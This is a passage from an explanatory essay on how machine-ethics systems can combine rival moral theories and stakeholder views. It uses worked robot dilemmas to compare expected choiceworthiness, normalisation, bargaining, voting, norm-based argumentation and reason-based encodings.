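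| Variance normalisation | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.34 | Partial rescue |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.20 | Patient |

Without the partial rescue, the first three rules would all choose the insulin and expected choiceworthiness would still choose the patient.

The favourite-theory rule is simple, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two objections to it. First, its choice depends on how we count theories. If we split utilitarianism's 0.6 equally between two versions of it, each would have 0.3, and deontology would become the favourite with 0.4. Second, the rule ignores stakes. It would require someone to choose an option that is slightly better according to a theory in which they have 51 percent credence, even if it is enormously worse according to a theory in which they have 49 percent.

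### What the theories have to supply

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on how much information the theories contain. They recommend a form of Borda voting when the theories only rank the options. They recommend variance normalisation when the theories also give the size of the differences between options, but these sizes can't be compared across theories. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness only when the sizes can be compared.

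FROBO's choice depends heavily on that last condition. Dividing all of deontology's scores by 3 doesn't change what the theory implies about its own options, but it gives the partial rescue the highest expected choiceworthiness. Dividing them by 10 gives saving the insulin the highest. Any of the three options can therefore win, depending on the unit for deontology. To defend rescuing the patient, a designer would have to show that saving the patient matters three times as much under deontology as saving the insulin does under utilitarianism, and it is hard to see what could establish that. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that some theories can't be compared at all, though they also suggest asking experts to judge many cases and inferring a common scale from their answers.

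Variance normalisation removes the arbitrary unit but still uses the spacing of each theory's scores. If the partial rescue scored only 0.1 under utilitarianism, because most of the insulin would burn, the robot would choose the insulin under this rule. The change wouldn't affect the result of Borda voting, because the rankings stay the same.

However, the spread of a theory's scores depends on which options the designer includes. A terrible option can widen the spread, and normalising then shrinks the differences between the serious options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread without any option that every theory rates worse than the same alternative.

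### Theories with different structures

A single profile can contain several kinds of theory. Utilitarianism normally specifies how much better one option is than another, while another theory may only rank the options or sort them into permissible and impermissible. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) set out a procedure for such profiles that follows earlier work by Kyle Bogosian and by MacAskill and colleagues.

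1. Combine all the theories whose scores are comparable into one, using expected choiceworthiness.
2. Give the options Borda scores under each theory that supplies only a ranking.
3. Divide every set of scores by its standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the credences and add up.

They tried the procedure with three language models trained on examples labelled utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based. They weighted the three theories equally because a survey found roughly equal support for them among philosophers. On a test of everyday moral judgments, the individual models were right 72 to 77 percent of the time and the combination 82 percent. The test contained few controversial cases, so this result is weak evidence of how the procedure handles real conflicts between theories. The "utilitarian" examples also came from people who rated how pleasant a situation was for one person, not for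 everyone affected. Three doctoral students in philosophy judged the system unhelpful to experts because it gave no reasons.

Converting rankings into Borda scores is controversial. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that it seems to give ordinal theories numerical differences they don't have. For example, suppose the designer adds two slower routes to the patient, which both theories rank just below the direct route. Utilitarianism now has four options below the insulin, and deontology has four below the patient. The weighted scores become 0.8 for the insulin and 1.6 for the patient, so FROBO now takes the direct route to the patient, even though both theories rank the original options as before. A defender could repeat Roberts's argument for treating all steps between ranks as equal, but that is a poor guess when two options are nearly identical.

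Tarsney has also argued that a theory with two categories, permissible and impermissible, differs importantly from one with a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to use Borda scores for both kinds, so the force of a prohibition depends on how many options the theory permits. After normalisation, the gap between permitted and forbidden options is 2 standard deviations if the theory permits five options out of ten, and 3.3 if it permits one. A strict theory therefore gets more influence over what it forbids, whether or not the violation is more serious according to that theory.

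### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as if they were parties negotiating a deal. They adapt a formula by the mathematician John Nash, which in the robot case selects the option that maximises

(u − dᵤ)^0.6 × (v − dᵥ)^0.4

Here u and v are the option's scores under utilitarianism and deontology, and dᵤ and dᵥ are the disagreement point, meaning the scores if there were no deal. One choice for the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score, which is 0 for both. Choosing the insulin or the patient then gives a product of 0, because each option scores 0 under one theory. The partial rescue gives about 1.03. The formula also allows lotteries between options, but none gives a higher product here.

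The formula doesn't require comparisons between theories, since dividing deontology's scores by 10 reduces every product by the same proportion and so doesn't change the choice. Splitting utilitarianism into two identical versions doesn't change it either.

If there are only two options, however, under this version FROBO holds a lottery, with a 60 percent chance of saving the insulin and a 40 percent chance of saving the patient. The odds also depend on the disagreement point, which has a meaning in real negotiations between people but not between theories. Suppose the disagreement point is what happens if FROBO does nothing, with a value of −1 for utilitarianism and −3 for deontology. The chance of saving the insulin then rises to 80 percent.

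Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar doubt with an example about charity. Many people who can't decide between poverty and animal welfare want to split their donation. A split can be optimal under the bargaining formula, but then so is a suitably weighted coin flip to decide which cause gets the whole sum. Few people who like splitting would agree that the two are equally good.

The answer can also depend on whether a designer treats decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories that disagree on both choices. Under one, the first choice matters slightly and the second matters greatly, and under the other the reverse is true. If she uses bargaining and considers the choices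 separately, she should flip a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it. A robot that makes thousands of decisions would need a similar joint calculation to find such trades, which is hardly practical. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem if the theories agree that the decisions are separable.

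In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether bargaining or expected choiceworthiness with normalised scores is better.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism occurs when a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because it assigns huge numbers to the options. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an earlier version of FROBO's dilemma, set in a burning residential building. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50 percent chance that they are still inside.

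| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **−100.99** | **−11.98** |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where FROBO can expect to save two people. Deontology favours the right room, because the duty to save a person in immediate danger is close to absolute. FROBO chooses the right room, even though utilitarianism has 99 percent of the credence. It would make the same choice with any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000.

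Szabo and colleagues formally define a rule as fanatical at level k if, for any theories and options, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would then determine the whole ranking. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. So is maximin, which ignores credences and lets the most pessimistic theory dominate.

Szabo and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the theories with the most extreme scores for an option, up to a fixed total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a limit of 0.1, it removes deontology and sends FROBO left. But if deontology had a credence of 0.11, the rule would keep it, and FROBO would go right again. The second is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median score, which they prove is never fanatical. But once one theory has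 more than half the credence, it alone determines the median, however low an option scores under the others. They therefore suspect that moderate trimming is best.

Variance normalisation would also send FROBO left. Szabo and colleagues don't consider this a solution, because they assume the theories' scores are already on a common scale and the large numbers express something real, such as the near-absolute force of a ban on torture. If that is true, a single person may have good reason to act on a low credence. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a 1 percent chance of committing a grave wrong might deserve similar caution. It is hard to say where such caution becomes unreasonable, but a credence of 1 in 9,000 seems a weak reason to abandon an option one is almost sure is right.

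The case against fanaticism is much stronger when the weights are shares of supporters. One percent of the public would determine what the robot does because their theory assigns larger numbers, and any group could gain the same power by claiming that more is at stake. Bargaining limits this power. In the two-room case, with each theory's lowest score as the disagreement point, it would give the right room a 1 percent chance of being chosen. That is proportional, but a fire brigade might prefer a robot that doesn't choose at random.

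### Experiments with theories as voters

Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting among theories in reinforcement learning, where each of the robot's decisions affects which situations it faces next. They wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the numerical scale it uses, a requirement they call proportional say.

The first method, Nash voting, trains a separate software agent for each theory. Every agent starts with the same voting budget and spends it on votes for or against actions. The votes are weighted by the credence in each theory, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. The second method, variance voting, calculates the votes instead of letting agents choose them. It takes the value of each action under a theory and divides by the typical spread of that theory's values across the situations the robot meets. A theory's vote is therefore stronger when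 more than usual is at stake under that theory.

The tests used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the robot intervenes. In the simplest version, diverting the trolley harms one bystander. Utilitarianism counts every person harmed, while deontology counts only those whom the robot harms by acting. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because the agents representing the two theories both used their whole voting budget. When the robot faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, the agents saved some of their budget for it, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the number of people always affected the outcome.

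A second world had a compromise option.

| Theory | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert it towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | minus the number on the track |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, because the stronger agent could always get its preferred outcome. Variance voting diverted it when the credences were fairly close. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the Nash voting agents without telling them which theory they would face, the robot sometimes compromised, which suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible for the lack of compromise.

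Variance voting has its own weakness, in that adding an action that is never best under either theory can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people, with scores of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The robot then did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. In a simplified calculation with ten people on the track and scores normalised within this one decision, utilitarianism needs more than 50 percent of the credence to get the trolley diverted without the doomsday action, and more than 77 percent with it. The extra action accounts for most of the spread in utilitarianism's scores, so the theory has little influence over the choice between the other actions. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting in the test.

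The experiments used tiny simulated worlds with two theories, and training under Nash voting was often unstable. The results are still useful for choosing an encoding. Software calculates a theory's scores, so a designer can ensure that its votes are honest. If stakeholders supply the scores, variance voting gives them an incentive to exaggerate the gap between the options they care about and play down the rest.

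### Ranking the theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of using credences. Its system compares whole plans whose outcomes are uncertain. For each possible outcome of a plan, it builds an argument that the plan was right. An outcome of another plan attacks that argument if, under some theory, that outcome is better and the other plan could also have been expected to do better. Each attack therefore represents a foreseeable reason for regret. A higher-ranked theory blocks the attack if it favours the original plan. For each plan, the system multiplies the number of attacks on each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

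Kolker and colleagues tested this on a dilemma that also involves insulin. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. New insulin will arrive in 200 minutes. Until then, Hal has a 60 percent chance of dying every ten minutes he goes without insulin, while Carla would have a 10 percent chance without hers. Under one theory, only Hal's life matters; under another, only Carla's does; and a third forbids stealing.

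| Ranking of theories | Plan | Regret score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Both lives and the ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |

Kolker and colleagues also tried a rule that allows theft with compensation. Hal then left as much money as he could, and the score improved from 0.237 to 0.147. That run also ranked Carla's life below Hal's, so the improvement may not come from the compensation alone.

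Ranking the theories requires no common scale, and no theory can gain influence by using larger numbers. But the top theory has much the same power as a fanatical one. If Carla's life comes first, Hal must accept almost certain death to spare her any risk at all. Stakeholders who think her life matters more, but not infinitely more, can't express that in a ranking. The method also counts attacks separately for each tied theory, so listing two versions of the same theory at the same rank doubles its attacks.

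The method also requires a lot of computation. Solving the Hal and Carla problem took less than a tenth of a second, but that problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm only for small problems.

### Credences that change with the action

So far, each theory has had the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil argue that a theory's credence should depend on the context and even on the action. FROBO is a small robot with little time, so its prediction that the blockade will last could easily be wrong. That makes a utilitarian judgment about the insulin unreliable, but the duty to save the patient doesn't depend on the blockade. Another of their reasons for adjusting credences is that rules work badly in situations the rule-makers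 didn't foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance.

One of their methods multiplies each credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If utilitarianism's judgment of the insulin has a factor of 0.1, its credence falls from 0.6 to 0.06, while deontology's stays at 0.4. Rescaling changes these credences to 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for judging the patient stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The expected choiceworthiness of saving the insulin falls from 0.6 to 0.13, while that of saving the patient stays at 1.2, so FROBO chooses the patient with or without the adjustment.

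The adjustment can also reverse a preference that all the theories share. Suppose two theories start with equal credence and score two actions as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Credences after adjustment | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1 | 9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Action b | 2 | 10 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 |

Both theories rank b above a, but a wins easily because its score comes mostly from the theory that gives high numbers, while b's comes mostly from the theory that gives low ones. This violates the Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate it under both of their methods for adjusting credences. Their proof also covers any other rule that lets a beat b under some credences whenever one theory's score for a exceeds another's score for b. The context must be able to produce those credences.

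A constructed case for FROBO also produces a violation. The theories are now ordinary utilitarianism, which scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and a two-level version, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. The two-level theory scores the patient at 3 by a rule about saving lives, and the insulin at 4 by calculation. FROBO's calculations are unreliable, so only the rule-based score keeps its full weight. The result is 2.61 for the patient and 2.2 for the insulin, even though both theories score the insulin higher.

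Szabo and Modgil defend this by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were once more likely than women to get in overall. They say women had the higher admission rate in every department, but among the six largest departments this was true of only four. The overall gap was still misleading, because women were more likely to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil argue that an action can likewise score lower under every theory but higher overall, because the theories are weighted differently for each action.

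The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that FROBO should act on the total. To find out whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly, we should look at each department, because the overall figure is misleading. By analogy, to find out which action is better, we should look at what each theory implies. The overall admission rate does at least measure the share of applicants who got in, while it is much less clear what 8.2 and 2.8 measure.

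The adjustment also requires more comparability than ordinary expected choiceworthiness does, because the theories must share a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. If the credences are the same for every action, adding 10 to all of one theory's scores doesn't change the ranking, because every option gains equally. When credences vary by action, adding 10 to Theory 1's scores gives a 9.2 and b 11.8, so b wins. MacAskill and colleagues set aside comparisons of levels across theories. Their first argument for taking moral uncertainty seriously uses a case much like the Pareto condition, in which someone is unsure whether animals matter morally and would enjoy a vegetarian risotto as much as foie gras. Choosing the foie gras seems wrong because it is worse on one theory and better on none.

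A better defence of the robot is that the two theories agree about the insulin only because both rely on the same shaky forecast. As with the two duellists, agreement that rests on a shared mistake deserves little respect. But then the designer should correct the forecast. If the blockade is likely to end soon, the insulin is worth less under both theories, and both may favour the patient without any change to their credences. A designer who still wants credences to reflect the context can adjust them in the same way for every option in a situation, which preserves the Pareto condition under expected choiceworthiness.

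Such adjustments also make more sense when the weights represent confidence in a theory than when they represent its share of supporters. A person can reasonably trust a utilitarian calculation less when it was done quickly on a small computer. But this doesn't change how many of the hospital's staff are utilitarians, and they might prefer that the robot get a faster computer rather than that their views count for less.

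## One dispute in several encodings

Encoding one dispute in several ways shows how much the result depends on the format. In an invented case, a care robot looks after a woman at home. She has stopped taking her heart medicine and wants nobody to know. The robot can stay silent, wait and remind her, or notify her doctor. Five people have a say: the patient, her sister, a patients' advocate, her son and her doctor.

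Human carers face similar choices. Home-care staff in *Blurred lines*, a study of patients' autonomy, met refusals of care more often than any other ethical challenge. *Ethics 4.0* asked people outside the health professions to judge a robot or human carer whose patient refuses medication. Participants found respecting the refusal more morally acceptable and saw the carer who did so as warmer, but they rated a carer who overrode it as more competent and trustworthy. Even a simple rating can therefore favour either side, depending on which quality the designer asks about.

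### Scores and rankings

Suppose each person scores the three actions from 0 to 10. The patient, her sister and the advocate each give 6 to silence, 5 to the reminder and 3 to notifying. The son and the doctor each give 0 to silence, 6 to the reminder and 10 to notifying.

| Rule | Silence | Reminder | Notify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | Silence |
| Borda count | 6 | 5 | 4 | Silence |
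| Sum of scores | 18 | 27 | 29 | Notify |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 0 | 5 | 3 | Reminder |
| Sum, with each person's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 2 | Reminder |

The sum goes against the majority because the son and the doctor each scored silence and notifying 10 points apart, while the other three scored them only 3 points apart. If the son and the doctor fear a death and the others fear some embarrassment, it seems right for the larger gaps to determine the result. Rescaling removes the extra influence, whether it comes from greater concern or only from using more of the scale.

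Small changes in the scores can alter the choice. If the son and the doctor had each given notifying a 9, notifying would tie with the reminder at 27. If the other three had given the reminder a 4.5, silence would win the rescaled sum by 3 to 2.7. Maximin would still choose the reminder after either change.

### Judgments about the reasons

Suppose the five people agree that the robot should notify the doctor if and only if the risk is serious and the patient does not understand it. They then judge each premise.

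| | Is the risk serious? | Does the patient fail to understand it? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient and advocate | Yes | No | No |
| Sister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 4 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

The robot should notify if the five people vote on the premises, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. Choosing the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with theirs doesn't settle the matter, because two sets tie at six: accepting both premises and notifying, and accepting only that the risk is serious and not notifying.

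The table shows what opponents of notifying disagree about, which the scores could not show, but it records silence and the reminder as the same answer. If the group decides not to notify, it needs another vote to choose between silence and the reminder.

### Norms and exceptions

Expressed as norms, the dispute might start with two obligations. The patient's norm requires the robot to keep a refusal confidential, and the doctor's requires it to report a refusal that endangers a patient's life. If the danger is real, both norms apply and attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for confidentiality and one for reporting.

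An exception can settle the conflict. If someone adds that a carer may break confidentiality when a life is in danger, this permission defeats the patient's norm, and the robot notifies the doctor. If someone instead adds that nobody has to report a refusal by a patient who understands the danger, and this patient does, the permission defeats the doctor's norm. If both exceptions apply, neither obligation remains, and the robot is free to do anything.

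The reminder is considered only if someone writes a norm about it, even though it is a compromise that all five people score at 5 or more.

### The same numbers as theories

The scores can also represent two ethical theories. One puts the patient's choice first and scores the actions 6, 5 and 3. The other puts her health first and scores them 0, 6 and 10. Three of the five people accept the first theory and two accept the second, so the credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

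| Rule | Silence | Reminder | Notify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | – | – | – | Silence |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | Notify |
| Variance normalisation | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.35 | Reminder |

Expected choiceworthiness is the earlier sum divided by five, so it also needs comparable scales. A person who accepts the health theory in general may still reject what it implies in a particular case, and a record of credences would not show that disagreement.

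### Moving between encodings

Some conversions between encodings are easy in only one direction, which is a problem for a designer who wants to let each person use whichever encoding suits them and convert everything to a common format afterwards. Anyone can turn scores into a ranking, but the ranking "silence, reminder, notify" fits scores of 6, 1 and 0 as well as 6, 5 and 3. If the first three people had given scores of 6, 1 and 0, the reminder's total would be 15 instead of 27.

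Philosophers have debated a more ambitious conversion, called consequentialising, which rewrites every moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. If it always worked, a designer could collect a ranking of outcomes from everybody, including people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". For example, a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes a ranking of outcomes in which a broken promise counts as bad. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this can be done for any plausible theory.

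The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes several motives for consequentializing a moral theory. Portmore wants to keep an appealing idea behind utilitarianism, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, without accepting utilitarian verdicts that most people reject. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. Lazar's aim is practical and the closest to a robot designer's. He wants to express a theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when the facts are uncertain.

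### Where the recipe runs into trouble

Suppose the robot could reveal the patient's secret once and thereby stop two home helpers from each revealing it. A ranking that treats all breaches as equally bad would favour this, but a rule against breaking confidences would forbid it. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking, so that in the robot's ranking its own breach can be worse than two breaches by other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend this on the grounds that agents have a special responsibility for their own actions.

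Brown thinks this gives up the idea that there is one thing, the good, that everyone should maximise. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if a single complete ranking of outcomes determines what is right for everyone. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
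- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the other is wrong whenever the first is available.

The rule about the robot's own breaches violates agent neutrality. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition, because every available option may break one of them.

Brown's main example of a dominance violation is a theory that permits any option whose total welfare is at least 80 percent of the best available. In the robot case, where the total scores are 18, 27 and 29, this rule permits reminding the patient (27) and notifying the doctor (29), since both exceed 23.2, which is 80 percent of 29. Adding the option of sending a nurse, with a total of 35, raises the threshold to 28, so notifying is still permitted but reminding is not. No single ranking can reproduce both results, because it would have to rank reminding equal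 to notifying in the first case and below it in the second.

Defenders of consequentialising have several replies. According to the encyclopedia, Dreier considers theories with inescapable dilemmas implausible, so he doesn't need to put them in consequentialist form. Martin Peterson allows circular rankings, where every option is worse than some other and none is right. The encyclopedia's definition of consequentialism is broader than Brown's and lets a theory use two rankings, such as what is best overall and what is best for everyone except the agent, so part of the dispute is about what to call consequentialism. Hurley makes the stronger claim that the strategy fails even for standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

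A designer can't avoid the problem by choosing a broader definition, because a table with one number per action can't hold two rankings, or a ranking that changes when someone adds a new option.

### Verdicts under uncertainty

Even a ranking that reproduces all of a theory's verdicts may not contain enough information for a robot that is unsure of the facts. Suppose a rule requires the robot to notify the doctor if the patient's life is in danger and to stay silent otherwise. When the robot is unsure whether the patient is in danger, the expected value of each option depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the rule does not specify. If wrongly staying silent is as bad as wrongly notifying, the robot should notify when the probability of danger is above 50 percent. If wrongly staying silent is nine times as bad, the robot should notify when the probability is above 10 percent. Both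 versions give the same verdicts when the facts are known, so someone has to specify how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

Absolute prohibitions are even harder to convert. The usual approach, which Schroeder describes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives infinite disvalue to an agent's own violations. If wrongful disclosure had infinite disvalue, the robot could notify the doctor only if it was certain of the danger. Most people who call confidentiality absolute in the absence of danger probably don't mean to require certainty.

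### Does losing the reasons matter?

Dreier argues that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are "really just notational variants of one another". In his example, one person holds that equality makes an act right without making its outcome good, while another holds that equality makes the outcome good and therefore the act right. He sees no real disagreement between them if equality has the same effect on what they should do. Following Philippa Foot, he doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome independent of what we ought to choose.

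Schroeder objects that theories also explain why acts are right. He cites Frances Kamm, who bases prohibitions on people's inviolability, the moral status of someone whom it is impermissible to violate. A ranking can count violations as bad, but a violation doesn't change a person's status, so reducing violations is not the same as respecting inviolability. Schroeder warns economists and decision theorists to be careful when using consequentialist models to represent other kinds of theory.

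The robot case gives a more practical reason to record explanations. Suppose the sister comes to think that the risk is serious but the patient understands it. She still opposes notifying the doctor, but only two people now think the patient fails to understand the risk, so the result of the vote on the premises changes from notifying to not notifying.

This doesn't refute Dreier's claim, which covers only theories that agree in every possible case. The sister's old and new reasons would lead to different verdicts if the patient became confused, but no designer can collect verdicts on every possible case.

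### Recording which properties matter

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, set out in full the reason-based format that List had presented at the 2016 seminar, which records the properties that matter in each context and how sets of them compare. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh, or tie with, those of every available option:

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

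Here K is the context, [K] is the set of options available in K, R(K) is the set of permissible options, N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in K, and ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with".

An example from Amartya Sen illustrates the need for contexts. A polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. When there are three sizes, the guest may take the medium or the small piece, but when only those two are left, the guest may not take the medium piece because it is now the biggest. No fixed ranking of the pieces gives both results, but a property such as "polite" does, because it depends on what else is on the plate.

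A similar structure could guide the robot. Silence gives the patient no protection, the reminder gives some, and notifying gives full protection. If she understands the risk, notifying also overrides an informed refusal. Suppose the sets of properties have this order, from strongest to weakest: full protection, some protection, no protection, and full protection that overrides an informed refusal.

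| Does she understand the risk? | Properties of notifying | Permissible action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full protection, overrides an informed refusal | Reminder |
| No | Full protection | Notify |

A designer could get the same answers from a ranking by treating "notify after an informed refusal" and "notify after an uninformed refusal" as separate options. This redescription is reasonable because each label covers many cases. But if every label described the whole situation, no option would ever occur twice, and the ranking would merely list verdicts. Fisher and colleagues also conclude that packing contextual features into the consequences is not very useful for encoding theories in machines.

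Dietrich and List's own format has a similar weakness. If "being option x in context K" counts as a property, the format can represent any set of verdicts without explaining them. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which properties to allow, and stakeholders may disagree about that as much as they do about the case.

### Cycles, dilemmas and changing reasons

Properties can sometimes remove an apparent cycle. Dietrich and List consider three options, in an example inspired by Larry Temkin: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or saving several billion from a very slight one. They assign the options total welfare values of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Many people would choose to help the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions.

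Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which an option has if someone would lose far more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the robot, or anyone else choosing, could save the dying person instead. If every option without this property outweighs every option with it, and otherwise the option with higher welfare wins, the structure gives all three verdicts without a cycle in the weighing. When all three options are available, saving the 10,000 ranks highest.

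The format can also represent dilemmas. Suppose the properties behind confidentiality and those behind preventing danger are incomparable, so neither set outweighs or ties with the other. If the robot can only keep the secret or break it, the formula then permits neither option. Dietrich and List also describe a weaker criterion, which permits any option that no other option strictly outweighs, and therefore permits both here. The choice of criterion determines whether the robot has failed whatever it does or is free to do either. A designer faces a similar choice when deciding what two preferred extensions mean in practice.

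Dietrich and List call a theory holistic if one property can change the effect of another, as the niece's regret did in the cake example. They call a theory atomistic if each property counts the same way regardless of which others are present. A designer can make a holistic theory atomistic by defining combinations, such as "objection caused by illness", as separate properties, but this makes the list of properties longer.

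Different structures can also give identical verdicts. Ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, can be written with Ana's welfare as relevant when Ana chooses and Ben's when Ben chooses, or with one property, "the chooser's welfare", as relevant for everybody. Dietrich and List prove that for any theory in their format whose relevant properties vary by context, some theory with a constant list of relevant properties gives the same verdicts. This is convenient when working with one theory but risky when combining several, because two people could agree about every case and still fill in the format differently. Merging their lists and their weighings separately might then produce verdicts that both reject, as can happen with value systems.

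### Comparing the encodings

The table compares the main encodings. Its last column covers the computing needed to combine or apply the inputs, not the work of collecting them.

| Encoding | Shows | Hides | Requires | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views and rankings | What each person prefers | Reasons and strength of preference | A fixed list of options | Low for Borda, high for Kemeny |
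| Scores | Size of the gaps between options | Reasons | Scales that people use alike | Low for sums and maximin |
| Duties | Which considerations conflict | Concerns missing from the list of duties | Agreed scales and training cases | Low once the program has a rule |
| Norms | Disputed steps and exceptions | How many people support a norm | Conditions, conflicts and priorities | High for preferred extensions, low for the grounded one |
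| Value systems | Whether people differ over priorities or over what serves a value | Reasons for the ratings | A rating for every value and option | Low for averages |
| Values cards | What people attend to when they choose | Verdicts and conflicts of interest | Interviews and judgments about which card is wiser | Low for PageRank, plus a language model for the interviews |
| Written principles | General commitments that people share | How people would balance them in a case | An interpreter | Low for counting votes, high for finding the closest consistent set |
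| Ethical theories | Verdicts on cases nobody has discussed | Where supporters reject a theory's verdict | Credences and a way to compare theories | Low for one choice, sometimes exponential for plans |
| Reason-based structures | Which properties matter and which sets outweigh which | How far one set outweighs another | Admissible properties and a weighing of sets | Low for a few properties, high for many |

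The encoding in the last row can quickly become large. Twenty properties that an option may have or lack form more than a million possible sets, and a holistic theory might need a separate place for each. An atomistic theory with additive weights needs only twenty numbers. A designer may therefore have to choose between representing how reasons affect each other and keeping the list short enough for people to fill in.

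Explicit rules and trained systems also differ in how easily people can check them. Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers can, at least in principle, use formal proofs to verify that symbolic moral reasoning works as intended. Training a system on examples avoids the need to formalise a whole theory, but it is slow and error-prone, and in the extreme case engineers must repeat it for each new system. With either approach, the seminar participants wanted some systems, such as driverless cars, to carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decisions for investigators. For the care robot, this record would help most if it included the premises or exceptions behind the decision, since the patient and her doctor might dispute those even if they accepted the rule.
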